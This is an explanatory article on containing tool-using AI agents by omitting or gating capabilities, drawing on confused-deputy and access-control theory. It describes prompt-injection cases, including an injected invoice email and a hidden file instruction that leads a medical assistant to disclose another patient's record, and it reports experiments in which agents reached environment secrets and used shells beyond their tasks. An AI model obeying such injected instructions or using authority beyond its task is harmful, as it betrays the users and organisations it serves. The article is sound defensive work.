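# Capability Omission and Capability Denial as Ways to Contain Tool-Using AI Agents

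## How an agent gets authority, and two ways to withhold it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to read mail, edit files, run commands or move money. Capability omission and capability denial are two ways of limiting what such an agent can do. Omission means that the builder never gives the agent a particular power. Under denial, the agent can try to use the power, but another program checks each attempt against a policy. Both ideas come from older work on operating systems, where "capability" is a security term for an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The term does not refer to a model's skill.

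### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To make it act, a developer wraps it in a second program, the host, which many developers call a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

The host and the model work in a loop. The host sends the model the conversation so far and a tool menu, which lists each tool's name, description and argument format. The model responds with plain text or with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so the host runs the matching function and adds the result to the conversation as text. The host then sends everything back, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool.

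OpenAI's *Function calling* lists much the same steps and includes a sample of the host's dispatch code, which turns a requested name into an action. The sample connects two names to functions, one for the weather and one for sending email, and raises an error if the model requests any other name. A request therefore leads to an action only if the host has connected the requested name to a function.

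So a binding limit has to be enforced in the host or somewhere beneath it. In the permissions guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, while the host's rules determine what it can do. However, for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the calls, sometimes several in a row, before returning anything to the developer's host, so a check inside that host never receives those calls.

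An employee might ask an AI office assistant to summarise an invoice that a supplier emailed. The host offers three tools, `read_mail`, `send_mail` and `pay_invoice`, but the summary needs only the first. Once the assistant has called `read_mail`, the conversation contains the supplier's text as well as the employee's request. If that text includes a line asking for immediate payment to a new account, the model may treat the line as an instruction.

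This is prompt injection, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. They call it indirect when the content arrives in an email, a webpage or a tool result. They distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. Paying an invoice violates no safety policy, but here the assistant would be doing it on an attacker's instructions.

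*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that conventional applications attach permission to a logged-in user, an object or a transaction. In an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and arguments written by the model may all come between the request and the action. A call to `pay_invoice` reaches the host well formed and under the employee's account, and the host cannot tell from the call whether the employee or the supplier wanted the payment.

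### Authority, handles and names

An agent's authority is the set of effects it can bring about, directly or through other programs, so its list of tools may not show all of it. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes authority from permission, which covers only what a program may do to things it can access directly. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read the file without having the permission. Likewise, an assistant with no payment tool can still pay a supplier if it can write to a bookkeeping program that pays every invoice it receives.

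A program exercises authority through a *handle*, such as a tool entry, an object reference, an open file, a password or an access token. Handles differ in how much authority they carry, which Miller and Shapiro show with two Unix commands that both copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes the program two names. `cp` has to open the files itself, and since the user could have typed any names, it needs access to every file the user can read or write. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program. `cat` needs no other authority for the job, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with the user's full rights.

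An open file passed to a program in this way works as a capability, since the same reference identifies the file and permits its use. `cp` instead relies on *ambient authority*, which a program has merely because of the account or environment it runs in. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the difference to where a system keeps its permissions. If each resource has a list of who may use it, programs need separate names to refer to resources, and those names carry no authority of their own.

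Tool calls mostly follow the `cp` pattern. The model writes the string `pay_invoice` and an account number, and the host makes the payment with its own bank login, so whoever influenced the string benefits from that login. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy because someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it to use that authority for them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies it to agents with tools.

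Agents that run on cloud machines often have a lot of ambient authority that nobody listed as a tool, typically through access tokens in environment variables or an open network connection. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) models an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, P) of model, tools, execution environment and authority. In this model, risk arises when P exceeds what the task needs and spreads through calls to T. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and ran four scenarios ten times each without safeguards. In a scenario with secrets in the environment, the agent accessed them in all ten runs. In another, it used the shell in four of ten runs even though the file tools were enough for the task. Goel designed the scenarios to expose these risks, so the results show that an agent can use authority its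 task does not need, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Omission and denial

Omission, strictly defined, means that the agent never receives a handle to the power at any layer it can reach. For the invoice task, the host would offer only `read_mail`. Its dispatch code would contain no payment function, the process would hold no bank token, and no other program the assistant could reach would pay on its behalf. A call to `pay_invoice` would then only produce an error.

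Denial means the handle exists, but a policy decides whether each use goes ahead. A *policy gate* applies the policy by receiving each proposed call and allowing or refusing it before it runs. Here the agent can still call `pay_invoice`, but the gate might refuse payments to anyone not on the company's supplier list, or send every payment to the employee for approval.

Product labels don't reliably show whether a capability is omitted or denied. Claude Code uses "deny" for both. A rule that names a whole tool, such as `Bash` for the shell, removes the tool from what the model is shown. A rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. In an example from Pi, an open-source coding agent, a disabled tool keeps its registered definition, but the host rejects direct calls to it. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), a formal account of agent hosts,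 models this as changing a flag while the action stays in the active description. OpenAI's interface has a setting that restricts the model to a subset of its tools while keeping the full list in the request, mainly to reduce processing costs. By the strict definition, the Pi and OpenAI mechanisms are denial even if no call ever gets through, because the capability remains and anyone who changes the setting can use it.

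Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, gives a more precise way to see this. The paper describes a monitor for coding agents and sorts concrete operations ("read this file for this purpose") into four nested sets:

A_avail ⊇ A_reach ⊇ A_adm ⊇ V

The outermost set holds operations whose tool the host has registered. The second narrows these to operations whose resource the running system can reach, and the third to those the policy would permit, now or after a later grant. The innermost set, V, holds the operations the agent can execute at this moment. Suppose the assistant's host has a payment tool and a connection to the bank, and the policy permits payment once the employee approves. Before the approval, paying the supplier belongs to the first three sets but not to V. Denial changes only the inner two sets, whereas omission removes the operation from the outer ones. An observer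 who looked only at V could not tell which design was in use. A log of past calls would not help much either, because a permitted call does not show how much earlier authority is still available, as *CreepScope* (2026) notes. That paper separates the authority a task requires from the authority an agent is granted, can reach and exercises.

### The layers

A power can be absent, or subject to a check, at several points between the model's text and the bank. The table follows the payment from the invoice example through six of them.

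| Layer | The power is absent when | A check here means | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool menu | The host leaves `pay_invoice` off the list | The host lists the tool but bars it for this step | Any other tool that can cause a payment |
| Host dispatch | No function stands behind the name | A gate compares the name and arguments with rules | The same effect under another tool's name |
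| Program code | A program the model wrote gets no reference to the payment function | The function tests each call the program makes | Libraries and system commands open to the program |
| Operating system | The process cannot open the payment software or its files | The system tests each file access against a sandbox rule | Tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Network | The process has no route to the bank | A proxy compares the destination with a list | Misuse of a destination on the list |
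| Credential | The process holds no token for the bank | The bank tests what the token permits | Anything within the token's scope |

The program-code row applies to agents that write a short program to call several tools instead of requesting them one at a time. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* lets a developer separately set which tools these programs may call and which tools the model may call directly. If a tool is allowed both ways, blocking one still leaves the other available.

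The lower layers have similar gaps. In Claude Code, the operating system can confine shell commands and every process they start. According to Anthropic's guide to this sandbox, the built-in file and web tools run outside it, so a sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands does not stop the file-reading tool. Conversely, a permission rule against reading a file covers the file tools and the shell commands that the host recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. University of Vermont staff also warn their users that file tools and shell commands reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

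Some protections combine the two designs. On Linux, a command in Anthropic's sandbox has no direct route to the network, which is omission, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each destination against a list, which is denial. The sandbox can also give a command a placeholder instead of a real access token, and the proxy swaps in the real token when a request goes to a host the user has named. The command never holds the token but can still use it at that host. Masking the assistant's bank token this way would prevent theft of the token but would not prevent a payment.

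### When the tool is gone and the power is not

Suppose the builder of the office assistant deletes `send_mail` and `pay_invoice` from the menu and the dispatch code, but keeps a shell for converting attachments. If a bank token is stored in an environment variable and the machine can reach the bank, the assistant can still pay through the shell, because the builder removed two named tools and not the ability to pay. The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, describes the general problem. Its tool policy filters by name, not by side effect, so allowing the shell while denying the file-writing tool does not make the shell read-only. OpenClaw's read-only sessions therefore omit the editing tools and deny shell execution when a call arrives.

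Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, measured this for one commercial coding agent. The agent listed the 143 tools its host offered in a single session and sorted them into ten classes of effect. For each class, Takashita then removed every tool that declared the effect, except the shell, and asked whether the effect was still reachable. The agent could still write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets from the environment. The other five effects, including messaging people and publishing, became unreachable because the shell had no credential for them, not because the tool list was shorter.

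This evidence is thin in some respects, because it covers one session, the agent did the sorting from the tools' own descriptions, and the inventory left out the host's checks on individual calls. Still, the pattern fits the definitions closely. Omission at the credential layer kept the five contained classes out of reach, but it looks fragile because the shell could still read secrets from the environment. If the environment had held a token for the messaging service, the agent could presumably have reached that class too.

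### What the choice turns on

Omission depends on how completely the builder has listed the agent's powers, and even a short menu can grant many of them if it includes a shell. Barbaste and colleagues describe an extreme case, Mini-SWE-Agent, an agent of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. Menus can also change during a session. In Takashita's inventory, only 43 of the 143 tools were visible at the start, and the rest appeared after the agent searched for them. Denial can also miss powers, because a gate can refuse only the calls that pass through it.

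An agent may still be able to misuse the tools it keeps, even when the list is complete. *ToolFence* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' calls, gives the example of a function that sends a given amount to a given recipient. If the builder allows the function by name, the model can still supply any recipient. If the employee had asked the assistant to pay the invoice, the builder could not have omitted the payment tool, because the task required it, and would have had to control the payee and the amount instead. Even an assistant that can only read mail can include a false account number in its summary, and the employee may then pay money into that account by hand.

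Containment also depends on what the agent does after it is blocked. When policy stops a call, the model receives the refusal as text and continues from there. When Anthropic's sandbox blocks a connection, the result names the blocked host, and the model may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user, a second model or no one reviews that retry, and an administrator can disable such retries. If a tool is missing, the model gets either no message or a technical error, so it learns less about the limit. In either case, the agent might stop and report the problem or look for another way to achieve the same effect, which is easier to find when it has a lot of ambient authority.

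A limit can also block legitimate work. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a fixed, narrow set of permissions blocked some steps that the coding tasks needed, and permissions granted during the task allowed them. The office assistant has the same problem when the employee reads the summary and replies that the invoice is fine and should be paid today. Without a payment tool, the assistant has to hand the job back. A gate with an outdated supplier list would stop the same payment, and in both cases the employee would have allowed it.

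## The confused deputy and the case for capabilities

A host that uses its own bank login to pay whatever account the model names has the same fault as a compiler from the 1970s. Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how that compiler destroyed the billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The incident convinced Hardy that capabilities, which had seemed neat but optional, were necessary.

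### Hardy's compiler

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file for optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also made the compiler count which language features people used and write the counts to a file in its own directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write any file in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.

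During a run, the compiler therefore had authority from two sources. It could write the user's files because the user had started it, and the files in SYSX because of its license. The user had no right to write the billing file.

One user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and supplied it as the name of the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found the license and opened the file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records. The check passed because it tested only whether the compiler could write in SYSX. The compiler was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging file, but it had no way to specify that in the request.

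Hardy rejects several repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access might want output in SYSX. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL specifically, but then each new sensitive file would require a revision to the compiler. The output code had been correct until the programmers added the license. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

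Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities to use for a request. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and others used kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. Meanwhile, the general rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen ANDs and ORs. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

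With capabilities, the programmers would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user would give it a reference to the output file. Each reference identifies a file and permits writing to it, so the compiler needs no file names. The user has no reference to the billing file and so cannot pass one. *The Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture with the same title as Hardy's paper, shows how to do this in ordinary Unix. A small launcher program opens the debugging file for the compiler, much as the shell opens files for `cat`.

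Hardy also points out that a solution without capabilities must protect the statistics file too. If Tymshare had replaced the broad license with permission to write only (SYSX)STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it as the debugging file. The compiler needs to write that file, so cutting its permissions further would not help.

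### From early capabilities to object capabilities

Capabilities were about a decade old at the time of the Tymshare incident. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had proposed them in 1966 in a design for a supervisor, the core program that controls what other programs can do.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computers. Two of them roughly match the two ways of containing an agent. Least privilege means each program runs with only the privileges its job requires, which is the reasoning behind omission. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, which is what a policy gate attempts. Tymshare's operating system checked the access that destroyed the records. A compiler limited to the statistics file would have had only the privileges its job required, yet a user could still have misdirected it. So a system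 can follow both principles, at least at the level of whole programs, and still contain a confused deputy.

Mark Miller's work extends the 1966 design into the object-capability model. Miller and Shapiro describe a system as a graph of objects, each made of code and a set of references to other objects. An object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds, and messages can carry further references. This leads to a rule they call "only connectivity begets connectivity": an object can get a reference to another only if it starts with that reference, creates the other object, or receives the reference from an object that already holds references to both.

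Ordinary object-oriented programming comes close to this model. To fit it fully, a language has to rule out a few things, such as turning a number into a reference, reading another object's private state, or communicating through shared global variables. C++ fails because it lets programs turn integers into pointers, and Java fails because it allows mutable static variables. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea of capabilities to limit code that AI agents write.

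### One matrix, read two ways

Computer scientists often describe permissions with an access matrix, which Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. It has a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each resource. The matrix for Hardy's case is small:

| | User's output file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | write | none | none |
| Compiler, by its license | none | write | write |

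An access-list system stores the matrix by column, so the list attached to (SYSX)BILL has one entry, which lets the compiler write to that file. A capability system stores the matrix by row, so the compiler holds a list that gives it write access to (SYSX)STAT and (SYSX)BILL. Both sets of lists contain the same three permissions, so the two designs can seem equivalent.

Miller and colleagues call this conclusion the Equivalence Myth. A matrix shows who has which permissions at one moment, but not how programs refer to resources, how they select a permission, or how permissions change.

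One difference between access lists and capabilities is how they handle designation, the act of saying which resource a request is about. Under access lists, names carry no authority, so the user at Tymshare could supply a file's name while the compiler's license supplied the permission to write to it. A capability is a single reference that both designates a resource and carries the authority to use it, so nobody can designate the resource without also supplying that authority. Miller and colleagues argue that no access-list system can have this property.

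Ambient authority also contributes to the confused deputy problem, because a program that relies on it never chooses which permission to present. Miller and colleagues compare this to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Storing permissions by row, as one list per program, does not remove the problem, because a system could still search a program's whole list for any permission that fits. Despite their name, the "POSIX capabilities" defined for Unix-like systems are also ambient, and one of them lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine.

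The designs also differ in how they handle delegation. Access lists have to name their subjects, which is hard when subjects constantly appear and disappear, so in practice they name stable ones like user accounts. This makes it hard for a user to start a program with only a few of the account's rights. In a capability system, each running program is a separate subject, and whoever starts it decides which references it gets. In an object-capability system, a program can pass a reference only to programs it can already reach.

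The point about designation is firmer than the point about delegation, because it follows from how access lists work, while the point about delegation partly rests on the systems the authors knew of in 2003. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later supported the main conclusion with a formal proof that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

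In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Jerry Leichter wrote that the 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues made some excellent points but "cheats a bit" by answering complaints about capabilities with extensions to the model. In the same discussion, Peter Gutmann accused Miller and colleagues of choosing examples carefully and offering theoretical solutions that might not work in practice. There is some practical evidence, though much of it comes from people who built capability systems. Hardy, who worked for Key Logic, the company behind a capability system called KeyKOS, reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems and performed excellently, but gives no measurements.

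### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formally defines the question of whether an access matrix could later change so that the wrong program gains a right. In its model, a system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks the matrix for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a list of simple steps. Each step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object.

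A command leaks a right r if it enters r in a cell that did not already contain it. Writing Q₀ for the starting matrix and ⊢* for any number of commands, the definition is:

Q₀ is unsafe for r if some matrix Q satisfies Q₀ ⊢* Q and some command leaks r from Q.

A leak in this sense can be harmless, since an owner who deliberately shares a file also causes one. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether the remaining subjects could leak a right.

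They prove that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. To do this, they build a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. Rights that subjects hold over themselves represent the symbols in the cells and the machine's current state. Commands change these rights exactly as the machine would change its tape, creating a new subject whenever it needs more tape. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm can predict this for every machine, none can decide safety for every protection system.

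Safety is decidable for some simpler systems, though sometimes only with a lot of computation. Harrison and colleagues showed that it is decidable when each command performs only one step, but they found the problem NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, so a fast general method is unlikely. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in part of that proof. Safety is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, but the problem is complete for polynomial space, so it probably requires exponential time. The 1976 result leaves room for proofs about particular systems and classes of systems, though Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it as meaning that safety is never decidable.

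The take-grant model is one such class. Researchers developed it in response to the undecidability result, and it fixes the rules in advance. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights. A subject with the *take* right over another node can copy that node's rights for itself, and a subject with the *grant* right can copy its own rights to the other node. Subjects can also create nodes and remove their own rights.

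In the invoice example, the assistant (node A) and a bookkeeping program (node B) are subjects, and the company's bank account (node C) is a passive object. B has the right *pay* over C. Whether A can acquire that right depends on the arrow between A and B.

| Starting right between A and B | Can A get *pay* over C? | Does B have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| A has *take* over B | Yes, in one step | No |
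| A has *grant* over B | Yes, in four steps | Yes |
| No *take* or *grant* in either direction | No | Not applicable |

With *take*, A simply copies B's right to pay. With *grant*, the right has to travel against the direction of the arrow:

1. A creates a new node D, with *take* and *grant* over it.
2. A gives B the *grant* right over D.
3. B uses that right to give D *pay* over C.
4. A takes *pay* from D.

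When all the nodes that pass rights are subjects, A can get the right whenever a chain of *take* and *grant* arrows connects it to a holder, whichever way the arrows point. If the chain includes passive objects, further conditions apply, but an algorithm can still check them in time proportional to the size of the graph.

Snyder also defines theft as getting a right without any original holder granting it. A can steal *pay* from B only if A can get *take* over B. The first row of the table therefore permits theft, while the second requires B's help. B might still help by mistake or because someone has deceived it.

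The "no" in the last row covers only the right to pay, so A can still cause a payment if B pays every invoice A sends. Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, addresses a similar gap for information. If A can read from B and B can read from C, an extra rule adds a path along which C's contents may reach A, even though no right has moved. Such rules cover the flow of information, so they would not describe the bookkeeping program's decision to pay.

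Real systems can also differ from the graph. Bishop calls a model "safe" if the unwanted transfer cannot happen in it, and a system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. For example, Shapiro, who worked on the capability-based operating system EROS, said in a 2004 lecture that it had a decidable access model and a verified mechanism for confining programs, but that nobody had verified its implementation or planned to. The take-grant rules are also quite restrictive. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concluded that the model could help find security flaws in existing systems, but only with extensions.

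### Revocation, confinement and audit

One long-standing objection to capabilities is that nobody can take one back. Once Bob holds a reference to Carol, no one but Bob can remove it, not even Carol's creator. David Redell answered this objection in 1974. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps a second object that can switch the forwarder off. After she does, Bob still has his reference, but his messages no longer reach Carol. If Bob has passed the reference on to Ted, Ted loses access too.

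This works, but Alice has to set it up before she shares anything, and Carol must not give Bob a direct reference to herself. Each forwarder also adds a step to every message, although KeyKOS and EROS reduced this overhead by caching the result. Access tokens for AI agents raise the same problem of how to withdraw access. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal for such tokens from the security company Semgrep, recommends forwarders with a "kill switch".

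Object capabilities can confine an untrusted program, although critics have also argued that they spread too freely to do so. The critics would be right if people could copy capabilities like keys and hand them to anyone, but in the object-capability model, Alice can pass Bob a reference to Carol only if she already has references to both. A customer can therefore start a supplier's code with no outside references and know that it cannot send data back to the supplier through the system's ordinary channels. Miller and Shapiro compare this to a pocket calculator with no wires coming out of it. Their guarantee doesn't cover covert channels, such as signalling through timing, or a service that was already running, because the customer cannot tell what that service is connected to.

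W. E. Boebert argued more specifically in 1984 that a capability system can fail to enforce a military rule meant to stop secrets from flowing down. The rule lets people with high clearance read less secret files but not write to them. Suppose Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. Both can read a low-level file, but only Alice has the capability to write to it. If Alice stores that capability in the file, Bob can get it by reading the file and then copy secrets into the file, where Alice can read them.

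Miller and colleagues agree that this breaks the rule in the system Boebert described, but that system lets capabilities travel anywhere data can. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems keep capabilities and data separate, so permission to read data from a file does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. Shapiro, one of Miller's co-authors, and S. Weber had formally verified in 2000 that this separation is enough to enforce the rule. Boebert later described the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark."

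The argument still holds when a capability is just a string of bits, and much of an AI agent's authority takes that form. For example, an access token in an environment variable is ordinary text, so an agent that can read the token can copy it into any file or message the agent can write.

The objection about auditing is harder to dismiss. In 1984 Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert pointed out that a security officer investigating an incident needs to know who has access to the affected resource. An access list shows this directly. Karger and Herbert proposed a similar list for capability systems, but Miller and Shapiro note that it would miss Bob if he reaches Carol through a forwarder. Careful use of capabilities would then make the list less complete.

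Miller and Shapiro reply that permissions alone never show what someone can bring about, since that also depends on how the programs in between behave. Hardy's case supports them. The access list for the billing file would have named the compiler but not the user who destroyed the records through it. Still, their reply does not give the officer a usable list. An investigator could at least start from an access list, since it names everyone with direct permission.

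### Whether capabilities abolish confused deputies

Semgrep's article retells Hardy's story for AI agents and sums up the benefits of object capabilities as "No confused deputies." This goes further than the research does. Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities make one common kind of confused deputy impossible, in which an attacker names a resource without having the right to use it. They add that a program holding several capabilities can still become confused if it tries each of them until one works, so to stay safe it has to keep track of what each one is for.

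Rajani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, showing formally that capabilities cannot prevent all confused deputy attacks. For example, Hardy's repaired compiler would hold references to both the statistics file and the user's output file, so a programming error could still send the debugging output to the statistics file.

A program can avoid the problem by identifying resources only through capabilities that its callers supply. A contributor to *Confused deputy*, a discussion among capability researchers, considers this too strict for many normal programs and offers a looser rule of thumb that a program is probably not vulnerable if it avoids rights amplification, which means combining references to gain more authority than they give separately. Miller (2019), in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, knew of no automated tool for finding likely confused deputies and noted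 that most formal models of access control cannot express the problem.

An AI agent is more exposed to the confused deputy problem than a compiler is. A compiler's code fixes in advance which reference serves which purpose, whereas an agent's model chooses at run time, after reading text that other people wrote. Quarkslab, a security company, built a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant to demonstrate this. Its lookup tool accepted any patient's number. When the developers instructed the model to look up only the logged-in patient, it refused a direct request for someone else's record but disclosed that record after reading a file with a hidden instruction.

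Quarkslab proposes two fixes, both in the tool. The tool can compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's number and refuse if they differ. Or the developer can remove the number from the tool's arguments, so that the tool always returns the logged-in patient's record. The second fix is closer to Hardy's, because the model can no longer specify another patient.

Removing the choice works there because the task involves only one patient, but an assistant that pays many suppliers has to choose among them. The host could give it one payment reference per approved supplier and no way to name any other account. This would keep money from reaching an attacker's new account, but a misleading email could still cause the assistant to pay the wrong approved supplier or pay the right one twice.

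## Leaving tools off the agent's menu

A misleading email can make the office assistant pay the wrong supplier only if the assistant can pay suppliers. The host could leave `pay_invoice` off the tool menu and add it only when the employee asks for a payment. The host would have to work out which tools each request needs and make sure the assistant can't call a tool that isn't on the menu.

### Fixed, per-task and per-step menus

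The developer writes a static menu before deployment, and the host shows it unchanged at every step. People can review it before anything runs, but it has to contain every tool that any task might need. Some systems vary the menu by caller. In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, the server lists only the tools that the caller's credential permits, so the menu changes when those permissions change. Even so, an assistant working for the payments department would have `pay_invoice` on its menu while summarising a newsletter.

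A per-task menu avoids this because the host picks the tools when the request arrives. If it picks them before the agent reads any outside material, an attacker's email cannot influence the choice. But the host has to predict the whole task from the request, and a menu for "deal with this invoice" probably has to include a payment tool.

A host that uses a per-step menu recomputes the list of tools before each call to the model, so a tool can appear late in a task and disappear after use. *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) compares several ways of filling such a menu. A keyword filter ranks tools by the words they share with the task. A state-aware filter shows every tool whose preconditions hold, such as a tool for reading a message once a search has found one. A causal filter also uses each tool's effects to plan a route to the goal, and its minimal form shows only the tools needed for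 the next step.

Across seven models and three menu sizes, task success rose from 32.1% with every tool visible to 85.7% with minimal causal filtering. This supports short menus, but the causal filter started with a formal description of every tool and of the goal, so it did much of the planning before the model received the menu.

### Making the menu binding

A model can request a tool that is not on its menu, for example because the tool appeared earlier in the conversation or an injected instruction names it. If the host's dispatch code runs any tool whose name it recognises, removing a tool from the menu only hides it. The host therefore has to check each requested name against the current menu when the call arrives.

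*Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a company gateway that computes a caller's menu from the groups the caller belongs to and recomputes it for every call. The same code produces the menu and the check, so the two cannot differ. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) covers separate tool servers, which can advertise whatever tools their operators choose. The host keeps its own closed list of allowed tools for each server and refuses any other tool before a request reaches the network.

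In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the `allowed_tools` option lists tools that are approved in advance. Tools left off the list remain available to the agent, and calls to them that need approval go to the host's general permission mode. The option's name can mislead developers into thinking they have withheld the unlisted tools.

It also matters whether the host checks that a tool is available before it consults the policy. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examines a Gemini agent that checks its list of active tools first. In the agent's Plan mode, that list doesn't include the shell. A policy might require the agent to ask the user before running some shell command, but in this mode the agent never asks because the shell is unavailable.

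Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, moves the check below the host, into the operating system. seL4 is a small kernel on which programs can act only through capabilities, and proof software has verified some configurations of it. Alhindi ran an agent in an isolated compartment where each tool function required its own capability. The model's menu listed every function, but the compartment held capabilities only for those the task needed.

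The test used two parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the data an agent's tools return. With every function available, attacks succeeded in 48% of 747 runs. When the agent held only the functions for its task, attacks succeeded in 7%, and the kernel blocked all 2,095 calls to functions it did not hold. An agent can therefore be permitted to call far fewer functions than its menu lists, and in this test the protection came from that limit on permissions.

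The 7% is close to a best case. Alhindi took each task's functions from the benchmark's reference solution, whereas a developer granting functions before knowing the task would probably grant more. Alhindi tested only GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and ran the prototype in a configuration that the seL4 proofs do not cover. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi reports this drop as statistically insignificant, but with 37 tasks the test could easily miss a real loss. Some tasks failed because the model tried a function on its menu and the kernel refused it, so the drop might have been smaller if the menu had listed only the functions the agent was allowed to call.

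### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

A causal filter treats a tool that deletes files like a tool that searches them, provided both lead towards the goal. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, add risk and authorization to the filter and call the result Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Each tool has a contract with six parts:

tᵢ = (dᵢ, Rᵢ, Eᵢ, cᵢ, ρᵢ, αᵢ)

Here d describes the tool in words, R is the set of facts that must hold before the tool can run, E is the set of facts it makes true, and c is its cost, which is 1 in the experiments. The risk level ρ is low, medium or high. The authorization variables α are facts that must hold before the host may show a risky tool, such as `recipient_confirmed`. The state s is the set of facts that currently hold, and the task is complete when s includes every fact in the goal g.

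Low-risk tools only read data or change only the agent's own working state. Medium-risk tools change the user's data in reversible ways, such as by moving a file. High-risk tools take actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders, or transfer value. Two people labelled the tools for the experiments and used the higher risk level when they disagreed.

A tool is admissible in state s if:

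R ⊆ s, and either ρ = low or α ⊆ s

To choose between routes to the goal, the host gives each path π a score, and a lower score is better:

score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρᵢ)

The risk function is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The operator sets the penalty λ according to how strongly the host should avoid risky tools. Before each step, the host does the following:

1. If the goal already holds, it shows no tools.
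2. Otherwise it finds the path with the lowest score and takes the tools that can run first on that path.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorization variables are missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing variable.

The method fails closed. If no trusted tool can establish the variable, the host shows no risky tools and reports that it needs the user or other outside help.

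Iyer and Babu's running example is "Reply to Dana's email about the budget and send it." At the start, the host knows the folder and the sender's name, and the goal is `email_sent`. The path is `search_emails`, `read_email`, `create_draft`, `send_email`. Drafting is medium-risk and sending is high-risk, so with λ = 2 the path scores 4 + 2(1 + 4) = 14. The menu first contains only the search tool, then only the reading tool. Reading the email sets `recipient_confirmed`, which `send_email` requires. The host next offers the drafting tool and then the sending tool.

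If a draft already existed but the recipient was unconfirmed, `send_email` would come next on the path, but the gate would remove it and the host would offer a tool that confirms the recipient. If the user had asked only for a summary, `send_email` would never appear, because no step towards a summary requires it.

The penalty matters when a long safe route competes with a short risky one. Six low-risk steps score 6, while a single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ. The two scores are equal at:

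λ† = (6 − 1) / 4 = 1.25

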